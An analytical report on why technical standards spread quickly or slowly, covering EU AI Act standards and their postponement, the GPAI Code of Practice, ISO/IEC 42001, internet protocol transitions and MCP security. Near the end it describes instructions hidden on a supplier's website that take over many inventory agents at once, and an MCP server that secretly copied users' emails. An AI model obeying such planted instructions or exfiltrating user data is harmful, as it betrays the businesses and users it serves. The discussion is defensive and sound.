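| 30 October 2025 | First draft, prEN 18286, enters public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote on it closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt it as EN 18286 |
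| 14 October 2026 | Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and maintain its AI systems. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, the Act's requirement to have a quality management system. A company can follow sound procedures and still sell an insecure product, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

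The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias, among others. The committee has also published a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, but neither falls within the ten areas.

EN 18286 took 349 days from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the first postponed rules apply. Companies would then have no time to put it into practice before the rules began. Later drafts may move faster, since the committee and the Commission now have some experience, but some drafts cover harder subjects.

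### Why drafting took so long

Part of the delay came from starting early. The European Commission made its first request 14 months before the final Act appeared, so the experts began work while legislators were still changing the text. The Commission later replaced that request with one based on the final law.

The committee also works by consensus and must answer every comment. In June 2025 it held internal ballots on two drafts, and both drew many comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. A briefing for the Council of the European Union included requests that national bodies submit high-quality comments reflecting a national consensus and support newly appointed experts. These requests suggest that the committee had been receiving too many weak or conflicting comments, and that some of its members were new to writing standards.

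The drafts must also fit together. A dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, their level of detail and the connections between them. A change to the draft on risk management, for example, may require changes to those on human oversight and cybersecurity.

Few people know both AI and standards-writing well, and many of those who do work for companies that can afford to send them to meetings for years. The EU-funded programme StandICT has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That may pay for travel and some working time, but not for years of regular drafting. The Commission also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for them to take part.

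One shortcut was to adopt standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. But in 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with them, according to the European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024). The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing standard for managing AI, could not satisfy Article 17 because its purpose and idea of risk were too different from the Act's. ISO standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act focuses on harm to people. For example, a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants may pose little risk to its maker's objectives as long as customers keep buying it.

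The hardest task is turning fundamental rights into tests. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants meet the stated criteria for a job. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist 50 men and 30 women. A standard that required equal accuracy for both groups would allow this, but one that required equal shortlisting rates would not. The criteria may be unfair too, for instance if they exclude people who took a career break to raise children. Engineers can measure all of this, but choosing which measure matters is a political judgement. The Commission's demand for reproducible tests with no arbitrary choices makes that judgement hard to avoid.

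In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency steps to speed up their standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a draft that did well in public enquiry could skip the formal vote, with any remaining comments left for the next version. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they also froze new projects and set up small drafting groups. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, so skipping the vote cannot explain its progress, but the smaller groups may have helped.

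### Who writes the rules

Speeding up the work added to concern about who controls it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it did not have this information either. It cited a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

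That figure does not settle the argument, because the "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and a head count does not show who writes most of the text. The Commission is right that drafting needs people who build AI systems, but those people often work for companies that will have to follow the rules, which is a good reason to publish their affiliations.

In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

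### The dates in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. Negotiations failed in April 2026 over AI in products with their own safety laws, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

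| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: sensitive uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery now follows a separate route. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. The new law also lets high-risk systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions. For some companies, this could make the late AI cybersecurity standard less important.

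The postponement has a lasting effect because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in January 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it can stay exempt indefinitely unless its design changes significantly. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

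### Was the delay justified?

The Act's requirements have been public since 2024 and companies may meet them in their own way, so supporters of the delay are not quite accurate when they argue that companies cannot comply with rules nobody has written. But without a standard, a small company would have to guess what an inspector would accept, and might pay for work that it later had to redo. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French company Mistral, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Although those organisations naturally prefer clear and manageable rules, they faced a real difficulty.

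Several member states had also not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules or assess products. Keeping the original date would have imposed costs on careful companies, while careless ones would have faced little risk of inspection.

One argument against delay is that it rewards slow work on the standards, because some of the companies that send experts to the committee also gain from late rules. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also spent money that their rivals could save by waiting, and after one postponement, others may be slower to prepare for the next date. The legislators limited this problem by choosing fixed dates, which apply even if the standards are late again, but they could vote for another delay, as they did this time.

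Meanwhile, people who apply for jobs, loans or public services have less protection than the Act was meant to provide. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but a rejected applicant may never learn enough about the software involved to use those laws.

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance. Writing them would have required many of the same scarce experts, but the possibility that the Commission would step in might have put more pressure on the committee.

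On balance, postponing the rules for new systems was reasonable, since neither the standards nor the inspectors were ready. Exempting the Annex III systems that reach the market during the 16-month delay is harder to defend. Their makers could also follow the standards once they exist, so legislators could have given these systems a later deadline, as they did for systems used by public authorities.

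### A faster code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they began to apply on 2 August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. Independent experts instead wrote a voluntary Code of Practice. They started in autumn 2024, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, less than a month before the rules began to apply.

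Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

The Code took under a year partly because it applies to a small number of developers, whereas the high-risk standards must suit everything from recruitment software to medical devices. The experts consulted widely but did not need the approval of national standards bodies. They could also leave more detail open, although some of the time saved in drafting later went into interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to say who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks serious risks,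 give those people enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which explains how to interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist, appeared more than 15 months after the Code.

The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption of conformity. That seems a fair tradeoff for speed, especially as the models change much faster than the standards do. But the Code is weakened by being voluntary, and developers can even choose to sign only some of its chapters.

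### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, before the AI Act was final. Like NIST's guidance on agent identity, it is voluntary, but an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic did so in January 2025, both about a year after publication. They could move quickly because they already had similar management systems for information security, and because a certificate helps reassure business customers whether or not competitors have one.

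To earn a certificate, an organisation must set policies for its use of AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls and regularly review whether they work. The auditor checks that this system exists and that staff follow it. The organisation defines the scope, so the certificate may cover only one product or department.

A certificate is good evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risks and keeps records of them, but weak evidence of security, because the auditor does not normally try to break into the servers or steal a model. Two certified companies can also accept very different levels of risk, as long as both document their decisions. The number of certificates therefore shows how many organisations have adopted a way of managing AI, but not which of RAND's attackers they could stop.

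Anthropic had held its certificate for nearly two years when it reported fixing those 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This does not mean the audit failed, since a management system is supposed to lead to faults being found and fixed. But a customer who saw only the certificate would not have known how many faults remained. EN 18286 has the same limitation because it also covers procedures. The European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems themselves is still a draft.

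## What separates fast transitions from slow ones

Half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handles used post-quantum key agreement little more than a year after NIST published the final standard. IPv6 took about 27 years to reach half of Google's users. The table compares these transitions with the others, measuring each from the first version that was deployable in practice.

| Case | First usable specification | Half adoption, or latest share | Independent deciders | Benefit to a lone adopter | Works with the old system? | Main lever |
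|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Half of desktop page loads by early 2017 | Millions of site owners | Protects the site's own visitors | Yes | Browser pressure, free certificates, hosting defaults |
| IPv6 | 1998 | Half of Google's users in March 2026 | About 88,000 networks, plus websites | Almost none | No | New mobile networks |
| DNSSEC signing | 2005 | 7% of domains in 2025 | Owners and hosts of about 380 million domains | Small | Yes | Registry automation and discounts |
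| RPKI signing | 2011 | Half of IPv4 routes in May 2024 | About 88,000 networks | Large, now that big networks check routes | Yes | Filtering by large networks |
| US chip cards | 1990s | Half of shops in 2017, two years after the liability shift | Banks and millions of shops | Little before the shift | Yes, cards kept the stripe | Liability shift |
| Post-quantum key agreement | 2024 (early version 2022) | Half of Cloudflare's human traffic by late 2025 | A few browser makers and large networks | Needs both ends | Yes, apart from faulty equipment | Software defaults |
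| Post-quantum certificates | 2024 (algorithms only) | Only pilots in June 2026 | Certificate authorities, hardware makers, browsers, sites | None until browsers reject old certificates | Sites must keep both kinds | Deadlines from 2029 to 2035 |
| MCP authorization | March 2025 | 30% of surveyed servers used OAuth in 2026 | Developers of tens of thousands of servers | Protects the developer's own server | Yes, and it is optional | App directories, software kits |
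| Signed agent requests | Still a draft | Unknown | Agent makers and websites | Sometimes negative | Yes | Checks by Cloudflare and similar firms |
| Top-level data-centre security | May 2026 (first revision) | Unknown | A few large companies | Protects the company's own models | Often needs new buildings | Company self-interest |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | October 2026 (one of ten areas) | Unknown | AI developers selling in the EU | Presumption of compliance | Other routes remain open | Legal deadline in December 2027 |

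The adoption shares measure different things, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. Google and Cloudflare also influenced several of these transitions, so the cases are not fully independent. Even so, one clear counterexample shows that an explanation is incomplete.

### Testing the explanations

Standards tend to spread faster when few people have to decide. A handful of companies turned on post-quantum key agreement for most web users, and China's RPKI coverage jumped once its national registry acted on behalf of the big providers. But the share of US shops accepting chip cards rose from 39% to 59% in a year, even though very many shops each had to buy terminals. And although the largest AI data centres have only a few owners, there is no public evidence that any of them has reached RAND's top security level.

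Standards should also spread faster when adopting alone brings a large benefit, but HTTPS doesn't fit this well. A site that switched protected its visitors at once, yet most of the web stayed unencrypted for 15 years after the specification appeared. Most of the protection went to visitors rather than to the site owner, who did the work. MCP developers can also protect their servers without waiting for anyone, and many haven't. The explanation fits RPKI and IPv6 better. Both need decisions from much the same networks, and RPKI, which gives a lone adopter more benefit, reached half adoption in less than half the time IPv6 took. However, RPKI was also cheaper and worked with the old system.

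DNSSEC has spread more slowly than IPv6, even though DNSSEC works alongside unsigned names and IPv6 is incompatible with IPv4. This is evidence against the idea that compatibility explains why some transitions are faster. Compatibility also lets people put off the work indefinitely.

Mandates have the most uneven record. US agencies missed their IPv6 deadlines and faced no penalty. The card networks succeeded by making shops that kept their old card terminals pay for counterfeit fraud.

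Two US government attempts to mandate networking standards show a similar contrast. The research agency ARPA could force ARPANET to switch to TCP/IP in 1983 because its contractors had no other way to stay connected. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that in 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered agencies to buy only computers that followed the rival OSI standards, starting in August 1990. OSI faded anyway. ARPA controlled the network and had paid for working TCP/IP software, while the Commerce Department was ordering agencies to adopt standards that were still unfinished and expensive to use.

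Penalties are not enough either. The EU AI Act carries large fines, but legislators postponed its high-risk rules because companies lacked the standards they were supposed to follow.

Gatekeepers moved key agreement to new standards quickly but have barely begun to move certificates. They cannot move certificates alone, and refusing old ones now would cut off sites that are not ready.

In the faster transitions, somebody could change a default or a price for many others without breaking much, as browser makers, card networks and the large networks that filter routes could. In slower transitions, browser makers cannot yet reject old certificates safely, and the registry for .com cannot automate DNSSEC without ICANN's approval. This difference does not explain why Chrome users in Japan and South Korea loaded far fewer pages over HTTPS in 2017 than those in the United States, although the same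 browser makers were applying the same pressure.

### Why people resist

Objections to the cost of a standard are often justified, but lowering that cost works best where adopters already have something to gain. Free certificates helped bring many small sites to HTTPS. Thaler reports that tax incentives for IPv6 in South Korea and Japan did little, as did mandates on private companies in Belgium and Singapore. The tax incentives made IPv6 cheaper to adopt, but adopting it brought most companies no new customers.

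Fear of breaking things can slow adoption even after the original fault is gone. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), standardised in 2001, lets routers warn of congestion without discarding data. Early attempts to use it crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to strip out the signal or drop the traffic. In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows found a safer approach, in which their servers would use ECN if a client requested it but would never initiate it. According to Thaler, support among the top million web servers then rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Few clients requested ECN, so it was still little used, but lack of server support was no longer the obstacle it had been.

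Some companies wait because moving first could send customers to a rival. If one website had turned on IPv6 and some visitors' connections had failed, those visitors might have blamed the site. The Internet Society, a non-profit, therefore persuaded competitors to try IPv6 together on World IPv6 Day. The participants planned to turn it off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on. At a later event, World IPv6 Launch, websites committed to keeping IPv6 on, and large internet providers committed to enabling it for at least 1% of their users. Thaler credits the coordination with raising deployment. It got the large companies started, though later growth came mainly from mobile networks.

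Loss of revenue or control is harder to overcome, because the people who object may understand the standard well. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) gives the example of internet multicast, which lets a broadcaster send one copy of a video that routers duplicate for many viewers. Many internet providers charged by the amount of data sent, so they stood to lose income and would also have had to pay for router upgrades. According to IEEE Spectrum, IBM's representatives on the OSI committees exploited disputes among the other delegates to keep the work in line with the company's interests. Nvidia's objections to chip tracking may partly have the same motive, but the company would also suffer a real loss if foreign buyers distrusted its chips.

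Other critics doubt that the standard is worth adopting. Sceptics of DNSSEC think certificates already provide most of its protection, and privacy advocates fear that signed agent requests will end anonymous browsing. Cheaper software would not answer either objection. Advocates make such doubts worse when they exaggerate. Thaler recalls that early advocates of IPv6 overstated its security and predicted that IPv4 addresses would run out years sooner than they did, which led some people to distrust IPv6.

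These motives are easy to confuse, because a company that fears losing revenue can present its objection as a technical one. Comparing the objection with what the company does with its own products is a useful check. For example, the chip industry called location tracking potentially infeasible after Nvidia had already announced software for it.

### Checking the internet architects' advice

Thaler and Aboba wrote their advice for the Internet Architecture Board, and Thaler wrote further advice for it nine years later. They compared eight cases and concluded that a new protocol needs above all to meet a real need and to benefit early adopters before everyone else has joined. Ideally, the benefits should outweigh the drawbacks for every organisation that has to change. Free software is the next most important factor. Technical quality and security matter little at first, partly because attackers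 become interested in a protocol only once it has many users.

IPv6 and DNSSEC fit this advice well, since neither offered early adopters much. Network address translation, which one network can install alone, spread easily. MCP fits too, as it met a real need and grew quickly without authorization rules.

Post-quantum key agreement is an exception to the advice only if one counts organisations that did not have to act. It guards against a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption, which nobody has built, and it works only if both ends support it. But Google and Cloudflare had their own reasons to make the change, and most users and site owners did not have to do anything. HTTPS is a more serious exception. A site could adopt it alone, and the need was real, but for most owners the benefit was too small to justify the trouble until other companies reduced the work and added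 pressure.

Thaler and Aboba also suggest allowing an average protocol five to ten years before calling it a failure. That is too short for security added to an existing system. By that standard, HTTPS would have been judged a failure in 2010, and Huston wrote off efforts to secure routes in 2019, eight years after registries began issuing RPKI certificates.

The evidence better supports Thaler's advice on planning. A good transition plan covers what people already use, what each party gains, the conditions for moving to the next phase, how to measure progress, what to do if the transition fails and how to tell those affected. The US Defense Department set its IPv6 deadlines without an inventory of its equipment, and missed them. By contrast, before Google turned on Chrome's warning for unencrypted sites for everyone, it checked that people would rarely see it.

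### Adding security too late, or too early

Bucknall and colleagues argue that AI agent protocols risk repeating the internet's mistake of adding security late. The early internet connected researchers who largely trusted each other, and some thought security walls were both harmful and futile. In November 1988, a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. Engineers have been adding security to the internet ever since. Bucknall and colleagues call this backlog of security work a security deficit and expect it to become harder to fix as a protocol spreads.

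If a change to MCP took, for example, half a working day per server, updating 1,000 servers would take 500 working days, and updating 70,000 would take 35,000. That work would be divided among thousands of developers with no common employer, and many will wait until the main AI applications require the change. The maintainers have already declined one security fix because it would have broken existing servers.

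But the total deficit depends on how long servers last. Many MCP servers disappear within days, and nobody needs to repair those. If new servers start out secure, the deficit can shrink even as the protocol grows. However, servers that hold customers' data are likely to last longer, and new servers reduce the deficit only if their software kit or hosting platform protects them by default. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit exist, not that MCP has one yet. They also treat the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. That claim goes further than their evidence, because MCP's developers had access to updated software kits on release day, which few internet engineers ever had.

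The opposite danger is standardising the wrong design. OSI, begun in 1977, is the usual example. Computer engineers and telephone companies on its committees disagreed about whether each piece of data should travel separately or along a connection set up beforehand, and they settled the dispute by including both. Companies then had to buy the specifications on paper, while TCP/IP's software was free. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

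OSI is weaker evidence against early standards than it appears. In *Fwd*, a mailing-list reply to IEEE Spectrum's history of OSI, Chiappa (2013) thought the article mostly accurate but too focused on committees. TCP/IP also had an early lead in users, which made it more useful to join. This supports Bucknall and colleagues, because it suggests that whatever spreads first is hard to replace and its weaknesses are hard to remove.

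MCP's own history is better evidence. The maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration only 16 months after recommending it, so developers who had promptly followed the advice now have to redo the work. The maintainers also added a way to send requests in batches, then removed it in the next version three months later (Delimarsky, 2026, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*). The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP had no formal policy for removing features until July 2026, so breaking changes could arrive without warning.

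These arguments apply to different parts of a standard. MCP's maintainers could have required from the start that remote servers check who was calling, and left open how clients should register. Instead, they made authorization optional and recommended a detailed registration method. A basic requirement is unlikely to become wrong, and it shapes the habits of developers who arrive later. Detailed methods are more likely to change, so they should be easy to replace.

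A stricter MCP might have lost to a more permissive rival. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols with serious flaws can still succeed if their designers leave room for repairs. The first version of SSH was open to interception, and its designers fixed this in the second. WEP, the original encryption for wireless networks, was too rigid to repair, but the wider wireless standard let engineers replace it.

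MCP now has some of this flexibility. Its maintainers usually wait 12 months before removing a feature, but they can shorten the wait to 90 days if attackers are exploiting a flaw that nobody can fix in place. Delimarsky reports that some large companies want old versions to disappear sooner and call supporting them indefinitely "corrosive tech debt". Those companies have staff to handle upgrades, unlike many small server developers.

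### What companies will build without being told

How much governments need to do depends on which protections companies will provide anyway. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects companies to build most of this infrastructure. Customers want agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer spending limits, previews and ways to undo mistakes. Website operators want to admit useful agents and keep out spam, so they have reason to support agent identification.

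The incentive is much weaker for risks that spread across many companies. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same AI company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website and takes over all their agents at once. No single customer would pay much extra to prevent this, because most of the benefit would go to others. Possible protections include pooling anonymous data on agents' behaviour to spot large failures early, and "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency.

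Chan advises governments to let agents' owners verify official IDs, since only governments can provide that, and otherwise to monitor security, fair treatment and compatibility. In Chan's view, governments should regulate or build systems themselves only if private efforts fail. Chan points to HTTPS as a security improvement that companies championed, and they did, but it took them most of two decades.

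Waiting for evidence makes sense for spending limits, because a customer will notice a bad one and can complain or switch. Waiting is riskier for failures that affect many companies at once, because the first clear evidence may be a disaster. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock markets only after the 1987 crash, and Congress created a council to watch for system-wide risks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments could at least agree in advance who may stop agents in an emergency, without prescribing how every agent must work.

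Bucknall and colleagues are less confident that the companies in charge will put security first. The small group that controls MCP could block a security rule that conflicted with the interests of a member's employer, and outsiders cannot remove its leaders. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of doing this. They suggest free tools that scan and certify servers, software kits that warn users about uncertified ones, and purchasing rules from large companies and governments. Similar measures helped HTTPS spread, but they can only promote protections that engineers have already developed.

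### Will AI standards spread faster?

Several features of AI infrastructure favour fast adoption of new standards. Three companies design most of the world's AI chips, and a few AI applications reach most users. Much of the remaining infrastructure is software that its owners update often, so adopting a new standard there does not require replacing devices such as card terminals or home routers. AI can also do some of the migration work.

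Companies had measured how much AI speeds up code migrations even before the latest models. Ziftci, Kim and Nikolov (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe 39 migrations that three developers carried out over a year. A language model generated 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated, from memory of earlier projects, that they had halved the total time. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) warns that the share of code AI writes does not capture all the value, and recommends measuring the time saved from start to finish.

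The scale of automated code changes has since grown. InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026) reports that Spotify's coding agent was producing 1,000 accepted code changes every ten days by March 2026. Anthropic reports that one developer used Claude to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The million-line rewrite took less than two weeks and cost about $165,000. Anthropic says such a project would once have taken four years and cost $3 million to $4 million. The new version passed every existing test, and the 19 faults that appeared afterwards have all been fixed. Many systems lack the large set of tests and single owner that Bun had.

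Cryptographic migration is a harder test, because a program can accept its own signatures and still implement the algorithm incorrectly. *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (Alquwayfili, 2025, since revised to include newer models) tested whether AI agents could move a small file-signing program from RSA to ML-DSA. The resulting program had to exchange keys and signatures with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and reject invalid ones.

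| AI model | Attempts that passed all 40 checks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8 with a short working memory | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8 with a long working memory | 36 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 of 2 |

GPT-6 Astra took about six minutes per attempt and Claude Fable 5.1 about three. Twelve programs from the smaller models could verify their own signatures but failed the outside checks. Some of these programs made the same mistake when writing and reading keys, so the two errors cancelled out. The four successes suggest that writing the code is no longer the main difficulty for the strongest models, though they were all on one small program and do not show that AI can migrate a bank's systems.

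Getting people to accept the code takes longer. At the website company Wix, the owners of the software accepted 88% of the AI's proposed changes without editing them, but only 60% of migrations were complete within two weeks, even though everyone worked for the same company.

Ivezic (2026), in *How Much Can AI Help With PQC Migration?*, argues that organisations will therefore save more labour than time. A team may need months to get permission to inspect a factory's network, and then has to wait for suppliers, approval meetings and business partners. If these steps happen one after another, the total time is

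T = H + S/k

where H is the time that depends on people and institutions, S is the time for technical work without AI, and k is how many times faster AI makes that work. Ivezic criticises a model by the researcher Robert Campbell that assigns eight years to technical work and two to everything else. If AI makes the technical work four times faster, the project takes 2 + 8/4 = 4 years. Ivezic thinks the real proportions are nearly the reverse, which gives 8 + 2/4 = 8.5 years. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring that below eight.

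Neither division is based on systematic measurement, and Ivezic runs a consulting firm that helps with long migrations, but the Wix figures are consistent with both. AI should help most where one organisation controls the code, has good tests and can install changes without asking anyone else. Many MCP servers meet the first and last conditions, so their developers could update them in an afternoon. It is harder to get those developers to start, and an abandoned server has no developer to tell an AI to update it.

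AI products also spread faster than committees write standards for them. MCP reached tens of thousands of servers in about 15 months, while the EU's first harmonised standard for AI took more than three years. Faster migration tools cannot shorten this delay, because organisations can't adopt a standard until it exists.

The threats may also change before the standard is ready. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people's weakness for scams stays much the same from year to year, while developers replace the models inside AI agents every few months. Each new model may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones. Some attacks also bypass authorization. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark worked as expected for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Checking who was calling the server would not have stopped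 this, because the callers were the users whose emails were being copied.
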